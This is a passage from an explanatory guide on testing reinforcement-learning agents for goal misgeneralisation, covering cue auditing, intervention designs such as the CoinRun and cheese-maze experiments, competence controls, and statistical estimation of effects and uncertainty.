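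The researchers also varied salience, which Déletang and colleagues had suggested as a reason agent A followed the floor. Agents in the dish environment receive several grids of yes-or-no values, called channels. One channel marked the cheese's position, and in the main experiments six identical channels marked the dish. When the researchers gave the dish only one channel, all the training methods were fairly robust even with very few distinguishing levels. Extra channels made domain randomisation much more likely to produce an agent that went for the dish. A cue that takes up much of the agent's observation therefore deserves more suspicion than a small one with the same correlation.

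No single percentage of distinguishing levels is enough to rule out a cue in every environment. In CoinRun, a platform game in which the coin normally lies at the end of the level, the paper reports that earlier researchers needed to separate the two in only 2% of levels to prevent the problem. Because such small shares can matter, an audit may need a large sample. If an analyst without access to the level generator samples 300 training levels and finds no counterexample, counterexamples could still make up about 1% of levels (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval), which was enough to change the result in the dish environment.

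### Features that agents pick up

When two features predict reward equally well, an audit gives no basis for ranking them. Brown and Young (2026) studied this situation on a large scale in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. Their agents moved through 8 × 8 mazes to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. The colour and shape always appeared together within a stage of training, so an agent could learn to look for red things, crosses, or some mixture of the two.

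The objects came in three colours and four shapes, and Brown and Young trained one agent on each of the twelve combinations. They then trained copies of each agent further, one copy on each of the eight red or black objects, which gave 96 agents with two stages of training. The main analysis covers both groups, 108 agents in all. For their predictive model, they added agents that had trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze, bringing the total to 298.

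The tests placed two objects in a maze and recorded which one, if either, the agent reached first within 200 steps. One extra colour and two extra shapes brought the total to 24 objects, which made 276 pairs, and each agent played 100 episodes with each pair. For most pairs, training had never rewarded choosing one object over the other, so the agents might have chosen erratically.

To find out, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and modelled the probability of choosing object A over object B as

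```
P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score(A) − score(B)))
```

This is the idea behind Elo ratings in chess. If an agent's choices went in circles, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, no set of scores could fit them. The researchers fitted the scores on three quarters of the pairs, and those scores predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. The figure covers almost all 298 agents and excludes near-ties, where the two rates differed by less than ten percentage points. The agents' choices were therefore fairly consistent, so it makes sense to ask which features they favoured.

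Shape generally influenced the agents more than colour did. Crosses had the strongest influence and black, which was also the colour of the walls, had the weakest. There were exceptions, which is why an analyst should test particular combinations of shape and colour. The agent trained on a red cross went mainly for crosses, but the agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Red predicted the reward perfectly in both cases, but how much the agent relied on it depended on which other cues were available.

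Earlier training also affected what the agents valued. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still favoured blue objects and diamonds at the end, although neither feature was rewarded in the second stage. When the two stages shared a feature, as with a red diamond and then a red cross, the agent came to value red more strongly, and crosses much less, than an agent trained only on the red cross. An audit of only the last stage would miss the blue diamond, so the analyst should trace every earlier stage, including any that the developers inherited from someone else's model.

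### Predicting preferences from the training history

Brown and Young also built a model called latent policy gradients that predicts an agent's preferences from its list of training stages. It simulates learning with ten adjustable numbers instead of the network's 4.8 million weights.

The model describes each object by a vector φ, with a 1 for each feature that the object has and a 0 for the rest. A vector w holds the ten numbers that change during the simulated training. A fixed matrix S controls how quickly the agent comes to value each feature and how far training on one feature spills over to another. The value of an object to the agent is

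```
v = φ · Sw
```

and the probability of reaching it, when the only alternative is reaching nothing, is e^v / (1 + e^v). With two objects in the maze, the model compares e^v for the first, e^v for the second and 1 for reaching neither, and divides each by their sum.

To simulate a stage of training, the model repeatedly adjusts w to raise the probability of reaching the reward object, plus a term, weighted by a number τ, that favours less certain choices. This second term stops the value from growing without limit. The gradient contains the factor (1 − τv), which becomes zero when v reaches 1/τ. If nothing else is in the maze, every adjustment points in the direction Sᵀφ, so a stage that runs to completion changes w to

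```
w_new = w + [(1/τ − φ · Sw) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] Sᵀφ
```

The numerator is how far the object's value falls short of its target. The update projects w onto the plane where the object is worth exactly 1/τ. This moves w by the shortest route and leaves everything else unchanged, which is why old preferences survive.

A small example with only two features, red and cross, shows the consequences. Let τ = 0.5, so the target value is 2, and let S be diagonal with 1 for red and 2 for cross, so that the agent learns about crosses more easily. All values start at zero. The agent first trains on a red cross, φ = (1, 1):

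```
Sᵀφ = (1, 2)        ‖Sᵀφ‖² = 5
w   = (0, 0) + (2 / 5)(1, 2) = (0.4, 0.8)
Sw  = (0.4, 1.6)
```

Red is now worth 0.4 and cross 1.6, although both predicted the reward perfectly. If the agent chooses between a red object that is not a cross and a cross that is not red, the model predicts it will reach the cross first 67% of the time, the red object first 20% of the time, and neither 13% of the time.

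Next the agent trains on a red object that is not a cross, φ = (1, 0). This object is worth 0.4, so it is 1.6 short of the target:

```
w   = (0.4, 0.8) + 1.6 × (1, 0) = (2, 0.8)
Sw  = (2, 1.6)
```

Red has risen to 2. Crosses did not appear in this stage, and cross is still worth 1.6. Reversing the two stages gives a different agent. Training on the plain red object first makes red worth 2. The red cross is then already worth 2 when it is introduced, so w does not change and the agent never learns to value crosses. Psychologists call a similar effect in animal conditioning "blocking".

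The fitted model had 57 free parameters, shared by all the agents. Brown and Young measured its error with the KL divergence, which is zero when the predicted and observed probabilities agree. The average error was 0.151, compared with 0.368 for a model that gave all outcomes equal probability. When they fitted the model only to agents with one stage of training, its error on two-stage agents was 0.185. On the full data, a version that used only the last stage did clearly worse, at 0.204, but a version that used both stages and ignored their order scored 0.153, almost as well as the full model. Knowing what the earlier stages rewarded is therefore much more important for listing possible cues than knowing the order of the stages.

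The study used one network architecture, one learning algorithm, one kind of maze and at most two stages, with a single random seed per agent. Brown and Young attribute the dominance of shape to the convolutional networks they used to process images. The many agents with similar training histories partly make up for the single seeds, but an analyst should not assume that shape also outranks colour for a language model, or even for a gridworld agent that receives symbols instead of pixels. To rank features for another kind of agent, the analyst could train a few small agents of that kind on objects whose features always go together and then separate the features in tests, as Brown and Young did.

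### What an optimal agent has to respond to

A causal graph can also show which features an optimal agent would need. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use causal influence diagrams, which are causal graphs that mark the agent's decision and its utility, the quantity it should maximise. An arrow into the decision means that the agent observes that variable before it chooses. For the maze with the floor, the arrows are:

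```
C → F,  C → R     the builder's choice sets floor and pill
F → T,  R → T     the agent observes both before choosing an end
R → U,  T → U     the reward depends on the pill and the chosen end
```

A policy responds to a variable if, in some circumstances, intervening on that variable changes the decision. The variable has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it.

Everitt and colleagues give a test that uses only the graph. The analyst deletes the arrow from an observation to the decision if that observation carries no further information about the utility once the decision and the other observations are known. A response incentive on a variable is possible only if a path of arrows still leads from that variable to the decision. In the maze, the floor adds no information about the utility once the agent knows where the pill is, so the analyst deletes its arrow. Paths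 to the decision remain from the pill and from C.

If a path remains, some environment with this graph has the incentive, but whether a particular environment has it depends on the actual numbers. For example, a graph with the same arrows fits both agents' training mazes. In agent A's mazes, following the pill and following the floor were both optimal, so neither variable had a response incentive. Only C had one, because every optimal policy must change its turn when the floor and pill change together. In agent B's mazes, only following the pill was optimal, so the pill had a response incentive.

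Which cues to suspect also depends on what the agent can see. If a wall had hidden the pill until the agent reached one of the ends, the floor would have been the only useful information in agent A's mazes, and every optimal agent would have followed it. An agent can also respond to something it never observes. Everitt and colleagues describe a hypothetical university that predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. Race affects which school a student attends, and the school affects the quality of their education, so an accurate predictor may respond to race through the school. Gender has no connection with grades in this example, so there is no incentive to respond to it, even though the predictor receives it as an input.

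Trained agents are rarely optimal, however, so they may follow a cue that has no response incentive. With `corr` at 0.9, an agent that follows the floor succeeds in 90% of mazes. Every optimal agent would follow the pill, but training that stops within 0.1 of the best return could leave an agent that follows the floor. Brown and Young's agents also kept preferences from an earlier stage that the later stage gave them no reason to have. The graph also does not show how strong an incentive is, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge, and the analyst must already know the causal relationships to draw it. The method is most useful for finding cues that any good agent would follow, such as the floor when the pill is out of sight. Retraining with the same observations and mazes would not remove the incentive to follow such a cue.

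### Saliency maps as a source of hypotheses

Analysts can also find cues to suspect by examining the trained agent. A saliency map shows which parts of an observation most affect the network's output. To make one, the analyst can calculate how much the score of the chosen action would change if each pixel changed slightly, or blur one small patch at a time and record how much the output changes. The analyst then colours the observation by the size of the change. If a maze agent's map showed that the floor tiles strongly affected its output, an analyst who hadn't considered the floor would have a reason to test it.

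The map can also miss a cue. An agent might go left if the floor is grass or the pill is on the left. In a grass maze with the pill on the left, blurring either cue alone doesn't change the agent's choice, because the other cue remains. A map that changes one thing at a time could therefore be dark over both, even though the agent uses both. Moreover, the agent never saw a blurred patch of floor in training, so it may react strongly because the blur is unfamiliar, not because of what the floor normally tells it about where to go.

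Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2020), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined how researchers had used saliency maps to explain agents that play Atari games. They found that the explanations were often subjective and that many could not be proved wrong. They tested such explanations by changing the games and observing the effects. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks and can score heavily by opening a tunnel through it. The maps sometimes lit up around the tunnel, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim for it. When the team moved the tunnel elsewhere in the wall, the bright area did not reliably follow. The bright area had coincided with the tunnel partly because of where on the screen the tunnel happened to form, so the explanation itself was confounded.

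They concluded that saliency maps are better for exploring than for explaining. Later researchers have looked further inside networks for candidate cues. Brown and Young cite Mini and colleagues (2023), who searched a maze-solving agent's network for the circuits behind its choice of goal. Whatever the method, the analyst has to turn the result into a claim about a feature that someone can change. For example, an analyst can test the claim "the agent turns left when the lower-left tiles are grass" by changing those tiles to sand and leaving the pill where it is, but "the agent attends to the lower left" is too vague to test.

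## Building test environments that separate the reward from a cue

To test whether a suspected cue drives behaviour, the analyst needs environments in which the cue no longer accompanies the reward object. The analyst can build these in several ways, which suit different questions.

Suppose a mouse has trained in mazes where cheese always lay on a dish in the top right corner. The mouse reaches the cheese every time. It may be following the cheese, the dish or the corner.

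### Five ways to change the maze

The most direct test is to move the cheese to another square and leave the dish in the corner. If the mouse goes to the cheese, it isn't guided only by the dish and the corner. If it goes to the corner, the cheese did not decide its route, but the mouse could be following either the dish or the corner, since the two are still together.

If the mouse still runs to the corner when there is no cheese in the maze, it doesn't need cheese to go there. This test alone doesn't show that cheese has no effect on the mouse, though, because it might have gone to the cheese if there had been some elsewhere in the maze.

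The analyst can also leave the cheese in the corner and move the dish. A mouse that goes to the dish's new square is following the dish. If the mouse goes to the corner as before, it is not following the dish alone, but it could be following either the cheese or the corner.

Removing the dish shows whether the mouse can find the reward without it. A mouse that succeeds may still follow a dish when one is present, even if the dish leads it away from the reward.

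Finally, to test the cheese against the dish, the analyst can put them on different squares, away from the corner and equally far from the start. A mouse that heads for the corner will go to neither. Otherwise, the test shows which object the mouse goes to first. The other object may also attract it, because a mouse that would go to either one on its own still has to reach one of them first. The result also doesn't show which property of the chosen object attracted the mouse.

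### All four combinations

A test that changes only the cheese or only the dish can be misleading. The table lists five rules that a mouse could have learned and shows whether each would take it to the corner when the corner holds both objects, only one of them, or neither. During training the corner always held both, and all five rules produce the same behaviour in that case.

| Rule | Cheese and dish | Cheese only | Dish only | Neither |
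|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go if the cheese is there | yes | yes | no | no |
| Go if the dish is there | yes | no | yes | no |
| Go if either is there | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Go only if both are there | yes | no | no | no |
| Always go to the corner | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Removing only the dish or only the cheese is not enough to show that the mouse follows the cheese. If the mouse still goes to the corner when only the dish is removed, three of the five rules fit that result. If it stops going when only the cheese is removed, it may follow the cheese alone or need both objects.

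Removing each object in turn is still not enough, for the same reason that a saliency map can miss two cues when either one is sufficient. A mouse that goes to the corner if either object is there will go both times, and so will one that always goes there. The two rules differ only in the last column, where both objects are gone.

The full two-by-two design therefore includes all four combinations of cheese and dish, with each present or absent. The analyst can build four versions of each maze with the same walls, starting square and random seed, so that any difference in behaviour comes from the cheese and the dish. Some cues, such as the floor of the T-maze, cannot be absent. That floor is always grass or sand, so the four combinations pair each type of floor with each position of the pill.

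### CoinRun

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues ran the tests that much of the later work builds on. They adapted games from Procgen, a collection of simple video games with levels generated by a program. In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of the level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is worth 10 points and ends the episode. The agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, all of which had the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

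The researchers then put the coin in random places that the agent could reach. The agent still dodged the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Because the test changed only the coin's position, it shows that the coin had little influence on the agent's route. It does not show whether the agent was running to the right, heading for the wall or returning to where the coin used to be.

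An agent that runs to the right will often hit the coin by accident, so its success rate means little without a baseline. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment, and their trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels. A simple script that kept moving right, sometimes jumping, got it in 55.50%. The team thought the trained agent might do slightly better because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava. In one level they show, the agent jumps endlessly against the right-hand wall while the coin lies behind it.

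The same team tested an agent trained with a proprietary method from the company Aligned AI. After a person had chosen between two candidate goals, the agent practised in levels with moved coins, without receiving the true reward for those levels. It turned back for the coin where the standard agent stayed at the wall, but its success rate was only 71.70%. The two agents' success rates are therefore close, even though one seeks the coin and the other ignores it. A test that placed the coin only where an agent running right would miss it should separate the two more clearly.

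A script is also an imperfect baseline because it lacks the trained agent's skill. Langosco and colleagues instead calculated how often a policy would hit the coin if the coin were invisible to it. Even agents that were always trained with the coin at the end missed it less often than this baseline, so the coin may have had a weak effect on them even though they mostly ran past it. Armstrong and colleagues note that they scored the agents differently, so the two teams' figures are not directly comparable.

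Langosco and colleagues also trained several agents, varying the share of training levels in which the coin was placed randomly. When they randomised it in just 2% of levels, the agents missed the moved coin far less often, and larger shares helped further. They describe this as a great improvement. Abdel Sadek and colleagues later summarised the result more strongly, saying that randomising the coin in 2% of levels prevents the problem.

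*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports another replication, which varied how widely the coins were spread. An agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect them anywhere in the level. Agents of this kind therefore do not necessarily fail when a coin appears somewhere it never appeared in training.

### What the CoinRun agent followed

CoinRun is still a standard example of goal misgeneralisation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment of this kind in which the agent ignored the moved coin and went to its original location. Moving the coin cannot establish that the agent was seeking that location, because an agent that was seeking the wall, or just travelling in its usual direction, would take the same path.

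Langosco and colleagues built levels in which the agent could pass through the end wall, to test whether it was heading for the wall, heading for the coin's old place beside it, or simply moving right. An agent heading for either place should have stopped there or come back. The agent reached the wall 114 times and continued through it every time, which fits only the explanation that it was moving right.

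The experiment also showed that different parts of an agent can respond to different cues. One output of the agent's network, the actor, chooses actions. The other, the critic, estimates how much reward is still to come, and training uses these estimates to adjust the actor. The researchers compared the critic's estimates on 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin. The coin made no significant difference, but the estimates were much higher near the end of the level. When the agent passed through the wall, the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the actor kept moving right. An analyst who inferred the agent's goal from the critic would have concluded that it was the wall, and so mispredicted where the agent went.

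### Position in the maze

In another game, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to steer a mouse to cheese that was always in the upper right corner. When they then placed the cheese at random, the mouse still went to the corner. They trained more agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner, and enlarged the region step by step. As the region grew, the agents found cheese elsewhere more often, but they kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large.

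In 2025, Abdel Sadek and colleagues built their own version of this maze for a more detailed test. They made 122 copies of one maze, with the same walls and starting square, and put the cheese on a different square in each. They ran one agent from each training set-up through all the copies and coloured each square by the agent's average return when the cheese was there. Agents from stronger training methods, or with more distinguishing levels in training, reached the cheese across more of the maze. Some of them still failed in parts of the maze, which would not have been visible in a single average.

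A case study in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) approaches the same problem by using a decision tree as the agent's policy, so that people can read it. During training, the goal was always in the top right corner, and a patch of lava also stayed in a fixed place. According to the study, inspecting the tree was enough to see that the agent had not learned to reach the goal in general. The test environments then varied the positions of both the goal and the lava. Changing both makes the test more demanding, but a failure could come from either change. Moving only the goal in some environments and only the lava in others would help show which change caused the failure.

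### Colour against shape

Langosco and colleagues also tested two visible features against each other. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line that appeared in random places, then put it in mazes with a yellow gem and a red line. The agent went for the gem in 89% of 102 runs, excluding runs where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem. It seemed to rely more on colour than on shape.

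Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, examined this result with more than 1,000 agents. They noticed that the two objects in the original test differed in more than colour and shape. The game shrinks each image before the agent receives it, which made lines invisible about half the time and gems about a fifth of the time. The gem was also a slightly different yellow from the line used in training.

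The researchers redrew the objects in pure colours and used small mazes without dead ends, so that an agent never had to cross one object to reach the other. They trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed, which set the networks' starting weights and the training levels. Most still went to a yellow gem instead of a red line. But when the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many went to the line. Neither line was yellow, so a general preference for colour over shape cannot explain the change.

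Ramanauskas and Şimşek propose an explanation based on how the agent receives each image, which is as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow combines red and green, so an agent can find a yellow line using either the red grid or the green one. An agent that uses the green grid can also detect a green line. An agent that uses the red grid detects the yellow gem much more easily than the green line.

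To simplify the test, they trained another 100 agents against black backgrounds, where a green line doesn't appear in the red grid and a red line doesn't appear in the green grid. When these agents had to choose between a red and a green line, roughly equal numbers preferred each. An agent's preference for the green line also helped predict whether it would choose a yellow gem over a red line, accounting for 56% of the variation between agents. The cue was therefore mostly brightness in one colour grid, and which grid an agent used depended on the random seed.

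This doesn't explain every agent. One preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it may have learned something about shape as well. The original competition could not have revealed any of this, because it used only one pair of objects.

### Keys and chests

Langosco and colleagues had earlier tested agents in their own version of the keys-and-chests game, in which only opening chests earns reward and each chest uses up a key. Training levels contained twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. Test levels reversed this ratio. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which showed the keys it was already carrying.

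The agent's total reward is hard to interpret here because a level with fewer chests may offer less reward however well the agent plays. Abdel Sadek and colleagues avoided this problem by using mazes with either three keys and ten chests or ten keys and three chests, so an agent could open at most three chests in any maze. They also recorded how many keys the agent carried. If it carried more than three in a test level, it was collecting keys it could not use.

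The two versions differ in both the number of keys and the number of chests. Adding levels with three of each and levels with ten of each would complete the two-by-two design and show, for example, whether the agent delays opening chests whenever there are many keys, or only when chests are also scarce.

### Misled or lost

When an agent misses the reward in a rearranged environment, it may be following another cue or it may be lost, and its success rate doesn't show which.

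Déletang and colleagues illustrate the problem with their pick-up experiment. Two agents learned to collect a reward in a square room, starting from random positions. Agent A trained with the reward anywhere in the room, and agent B only with the reward in the southern quadrant. In 1,000 test rollouts per agent, the researchers took situations with the reward in the south, moved it to an arbitrary place and recorded whether the agent collected it.

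| Quadrant to which the reward moved | Agent A collected it | Agent B collected it |
|---|---|---|
| South | 98.8% | 98.6% |
| West | 98.8% | 71.1% |
| East | 98.7% | 50.7% |
| North | 98.5% | 23.0% |

Without the intervention, the agents would have looked almost equally good, at 98.8% and 96.5%. Agent B's results average about 61% over the four quadrants, but it was nearly perfect in the south and often failed in the north. Testing each quadrant separately reveals this difference, which the average hides, and the researchers suggest dividing the room more finely to learn more.

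They also point out that agent B does worse as the reward moves further from the south, which suggests that it learned something that carries over to nearby places. But distance cannot be the whole explanation, because east and west are equally far from the south, and the gap of 20 percentage points between them is much too large to be due to chance with about 250 rollouts in each quadrant.

The experiment recorded only whether the agent collected the reward. When the reward was in the north, agent B might have gone to the south out of habit or wandered around the room. Recording its path would help to tell these explanations apart. If it repeatedly went straight to the south, it was probably following its old habit.

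Langosco and colleagues turn this idea into a calculation. For a recorded path τ, they compare how well two kinds of explanation predict it:

```
p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)     moving towards some goal R
p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d)     following some simple rule d
```

Here η is the weight given to each goal or rule beforehand. In the gridworld, each possible goal is a square to reach, and each simple rule chooses a move based on the kind of square directly ahead. If the reward is low and p_agt is larger than p_dev, the agent is probably pursuing the wrong goal. If p_dev is larger, it is probably not pursuing a goal.

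A simplified example shows why a direct path is strong evidence that an agent is heading for a particular place. Suppose the only shortest route to a corner takes ten moves. An agent that heads there but makes a random move one time in ten picks the right direction with probability 0.9 + 0.1/4 = 0.925, so it completes the route without a mistake with probability 0.925¹⁰, or about 0.46. If 400 destinations were equally likely at the start, the corner contributes 0.46/400, or about 0.001, to p_agt. An agent that moved at random would take the same path with probability (1/4)¹⁰, or about one in a million. Even after dividing by the 400 possible destinations, the probability for an agent heading to the corner is more than 1,000 times higher.

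The researchers checked the method on paths they generated themselves. It gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the goal's old location was goal-directed, and 0.0674 for a path that wandered at random until it met a memorised route. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments and that sensible weights for the possible goals are hard to choose.

### Control tests for competence

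Simpler measures are often enough, such as the number of steps, which Ramanauskas and Şimşek used. In their small mazes, a trained agent reached an object in 4 steps on average, and an agent moving at random took 96. An agent that reaches the wrong object in about 4 steps can therefore still navigate. The average can mislead if the agent gets stuck in some mazes. With a limit of 500 steps, an agent that takes 4 steps in 60% of mazes and never finishes the rest has an average of about 200 and a median of 4, so it is worth reporting both.

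They also measured how often an agent would reach an object by accident. An agent heading for a yellow line stepped on an invisible object about 20% of the time. Even an agent that always headed for one object would therefore sometimes cross the other on the way, so they treated choosing one object in 80% of runs as a full preference.

An agent that is competent in the old environments may not be competent in the new ones. Langosco and colleagues used levels from the training environments to count how often the CoinRun agents died or got stuck. Abdel Sadek and colleagues checked competence in both the old and new environments. Their agents scored well on ordinary levels after almost every kind of training. In the rearranged levels, the researchers also scored each agent as if the corner or the dish had been the goal, although they had never rewarded it for reaching either. These scores were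 generally high where the true scores were low, so the agents could still navigate the rearranged levels.

The rearranged task must also be solvable. Some of the test mazes used by Abdel Sadek and colleagues were not, so they used agents trained entirely on rearranged levels to show how high a score to expect. Agent A serves the same purpose in the pick-up experiment. It succeeded in all four quadrants, so agent B's failures cannot be due to an unreachable reward.

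### The objection from unfamiliar environments

All these tests place an agent in situations unlike those in its training, so its behaviour may reflect only confusion. The CoinRun agent had never seen a coin in the middle of a level, and Langosco and colleagues suggest that an agent might not recognise one there. If so, running past the coin doesn't prove that the agent ignored it during training.

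If moving the coin leaves the agent's route unchanged, the coin's position does not guide the agent in those levels, whether or not the agent recognises the coin. This causal result holds despite the objection, and it matters to anyone who plans to use the agent in such levels. The objection does cast doubt on the further conclusion that the agent was following the same cue in training.

Smaller changes make that conclusion safer. In the environment where cheese normally lies on a dish, both objects appear all over the maze during training, so separating them creates a new combination without putting either in an unfamiliar place. Where the reward's position was fixed, the analyst can use the 122 copies of the maze to move it one square at a time. If a mouse runs past cheese one square from the cheese's usual corner, confusion is a less convincing explanation than if the cheese is on the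 far side of the maze.

The analyst can also add a matched control, which changes the environment by a similar amount but keeps the reward and the cue together. For example, the analyst might leave the cheese on its dish in the corner but change the walls or add a strange object nearby. A mouse that is confused by any novelty should fail this test too. In the pick-up experiment's version of this control, the researchers moved the reward to a place in the southern quadrant. Agent B still collected it in 98.6% of rollouts, so moving the reward did not by itself disrupt the agent's behaviour.

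The control sometimes shows that the sceptic is right. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested their agents with a yellow gem and a blue line, some took far longer to reach either object, while others with the same training remained competent. The slower agents' choices in that test are poor evidence of what they had learned to look for.

Testing an agent in several independent rearrangements provides a further check, because a confused agent is unlikely to show the same pattern in all of them. In CoinRun, moving the coin and opening the wall both gave results that fit an agent moving right. Brown and Young used far more rearrangements, testing agents from over 100 training pipelines in more than 250 unfamiliar environments each. Further tests can also overturn a conclusion that depends on one arrangement, as the test with the green line did for the supposed preference for colour.

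Even a consistent pattern of behaviour may be specific to the agent tested. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, again changing only the random seed, and tested them on 11 pairs of objects. Only one agent both navigated well and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. An analyst who tested only that agent could have described its behaviour correctly but been wrong about what the training usually produces.

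## Estimating the effect and stating its uncertainty

Testing an agent in rearranged environments produces counts, such as 248 left turns in 248 rollouts. The analyst then has to estimate the effect from these counts and work out how far chance could have moved the estimate. It also matters whether the estimate describes only the tested agent or all agents that the same training would produce.

### From counts to a probability

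Suppose an agent goes left in k of n rollouts, and let p be the unknown probability that it goes left in mazes of that kind. A flat prior treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely before the test. After the test, by Bayes' rule, the probability density of each value is proportional to the chance of getting the observed counts if that value were true:

```
density of p  ∝  p^k (1 − p)^(n − k)
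```

Statisticians call this a Beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k + 1. Its mean follows from a standard result, that the integral of p^a (1 − p)^b from 0 to 1 is a! b! / (a + b + 1)!:

```
mean = [(k + 1)! (n − k)! / (n + 2)!] ÷ [k! (n − k)! / (n + 1)!]
     = (k + 1) / (n + 2)
```

If the agent turns left in all 248 of 248 rollouts, the estimate is 249/250 = 0.996. Déletang and colleagues report this figure repeatedly, probably for perfect scores. The paper does not give the counts, and a perfect score over any number of rollouts from 221 to 283 would round to the same figure.

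The estimate is 0.996 even though the agent succeeded in all 248 rollouts. The Beta distribution puts 95% of its probability between 0.985 and 0.9999, so the agent may never fail, or it may fail about once in 70 rollouts.

The usual 95% interval is k/n plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is the square root of (k/n)(1 − k/n)/n. With a perfect score the standard error is zero, so the interval has zero width whether there were 248 rollouts or three. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested such intervals on simulated data with known true probabilities. With 100 observations, the 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, and smaller samples did worse. They recommend either the Beta distribution or the Wilson interval, a formula designed for proportions. For a perfect score in 248 rollouts, the Wilson interval is 0.985 to 1.

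The prior affects the estimate most when a cell has few rollouts. After four successes in four rollouts, the flat prior, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, gives an estimate of 0.83, while a prior that adds half of each gives 0.90. After 248 successes in 248 rollouts, the two estimates are 0.996 and 0.998.

### An interval for agent A's effect

Agent A, which followed the floor, went left with an estimated probability of 0.536 when the experimenters put the pill on the left and 0.527 when they put it on the right. Assume that each figure comes from 500 rollouts. The standard error of the difference and the 95% interval are then:

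```
standard error = √(0.536 × 0.464 / 500 + 0.527 × 0.473 / 500) = 0.032
95% interval   = 0.009 ± 1.96 × 0.032 = −0.053 to 0.071
```

The result is compatible with both no effect and an effect of seven percentage points, so the analyst can say that the pill's average effect on agent A is small, but not that it is zero.

Because agent A follows the floor, most of this uncertainty comes from how many grass mazes each group of rollouts happens to contain. If grass made up 53.2% of the mazes with the pill on the left and 52.3% of those with the pill on the right, that imbalance would explain the whole 0.009 even if the agent ignored the pill. (The adjustment formula should have removed such an imbalance, so the two published figures may come from separate batches of rollouts.) *A Primer on the Analysis of Randomized Experiments* (2024) calls this kind of error "ex-post bias". A comparison of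 randomly assigned groups is right on average over all possible assignments, but it can be off in the one that occurred.

The analyst can reduce the error by estimating the pill's effect separately on each floor and then averaging the two effects. Statisticians call this post-stratification, and as *Worth Weighting?* (2017) explains, it improves precision most when outcomes differ greatly between the groups. Agent A is an extreme case. Take 250 rollouts for each combination of floor and pill position, with probabilities of going left of 0.996 on grass and 0.013 on sand, wherever the pill is:

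```
variance of the effect on grass = 2 × 0.996 × 0.004 / 250 = 0.000032
variance of the effect on sand  = 2 × 0.013 × 0.987 / 250 = 0.000103
standard error of the average   = √(0.25 × 0.000032 + 0.25 × 0.000103) = 0.0058
95% interval                    = 0 ± 0.011
```

Separating the floors reduces the margin of error from 0.062 to 0.011. Without this separation, the analyst would need about 30 times as many rollouts to get the same precision. The calculation uses the flat-prior estimates because a perfect raw score would again give a standard error of zero.

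Running each starting maze twice, once with the pill on each side, has a similar benefit. The floor is the same in both runs, so subtracting one result from the other cancels its influence. Each pair then counts as one observation.

Both intervals assume that the observations are independent. The maze in this experiment has only four versions, and each agent samples its actions from the probabilities its network outputs. Repeated rollouts of one version therefore differ only because of this sampling. If the agent always took its most probable action, four rollouts, one per version, would show everything it does in these mazes, and another 1,000 would add no information.

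In an environment with many levels, 100 rollouts in each of ten levels reveal less about new levels than one rollout in each of 1,000. Bowyer and colleagues simulated a similar problem, in which test questions came in related groups. Only a Bayesian model that allowed for differences between the groups gave intervals of the right width at every sample size they tried.

### Two agents with the same average effect

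Even a precise average can fail to show how an agent behaves. In an invented example using the grass and sand mazes, one agent goes to the pill on grass but ignores it on sand, where it picks an end at random. Another goes to the pill three times out of four on either floor. The table gives the probability that each agent goes left.

| Maze | Grass-only agent | Uniform agent |
|---|---|---|
| Grass, pill left | 1 | 0.75 |
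| Grass, pill right | 0 | 0.25 |
| Sand, pill left | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Sand, pill right | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Pill's effect on grass | 1 | 0.5 |
| Pill's effect on sand | 0 | 0.5 |
| Pill's average effect | 0.5 | 0.5 |

When both floors are equally common, the two agents also match at each pill position, going left 75% of the time when the pill is on the left and 25% when it is on the right. Testing the floor separately doesn't distinguish them either, because each agent goes left half the time on each floor, averaged over pill positions. The floor's average effect is therefore zero for both agents, even though the pill influences the grass-only agent only on grass.

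Two variables interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other. Here the interaction is the pill's effect on grass minus its effect on sand, which is 1 for the grass-only agent and 0 for the uniform agent. In a building with only sand floors, the grass-only agent would find the pill half the time and the uniform agent three quarters of the time. With only grass floors, the grass-only agent would always find it. To predict either agent's success, an analyst needs the mixture of floors and the results for each combination as well as the average effect of 0.5, so a report should include all four cells with their counts.

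An interaction is harder to estimate than an average effect. With 250 rollouts per cell, the 95% margin of error for the uniform agent is about 0.05 for the average effect and about 0.11 for the interaction. Halving the interaction's margin would take four times as many rollouts.

An interaction can also appear on one scale but not another. If moving the pill raises the probability of going left from 0.5 to 0.75 on one floor and from 0.75 to 0.9 on the other, the effects differ in percentage points but are equal in log-odds, because the odds triple in both cases.

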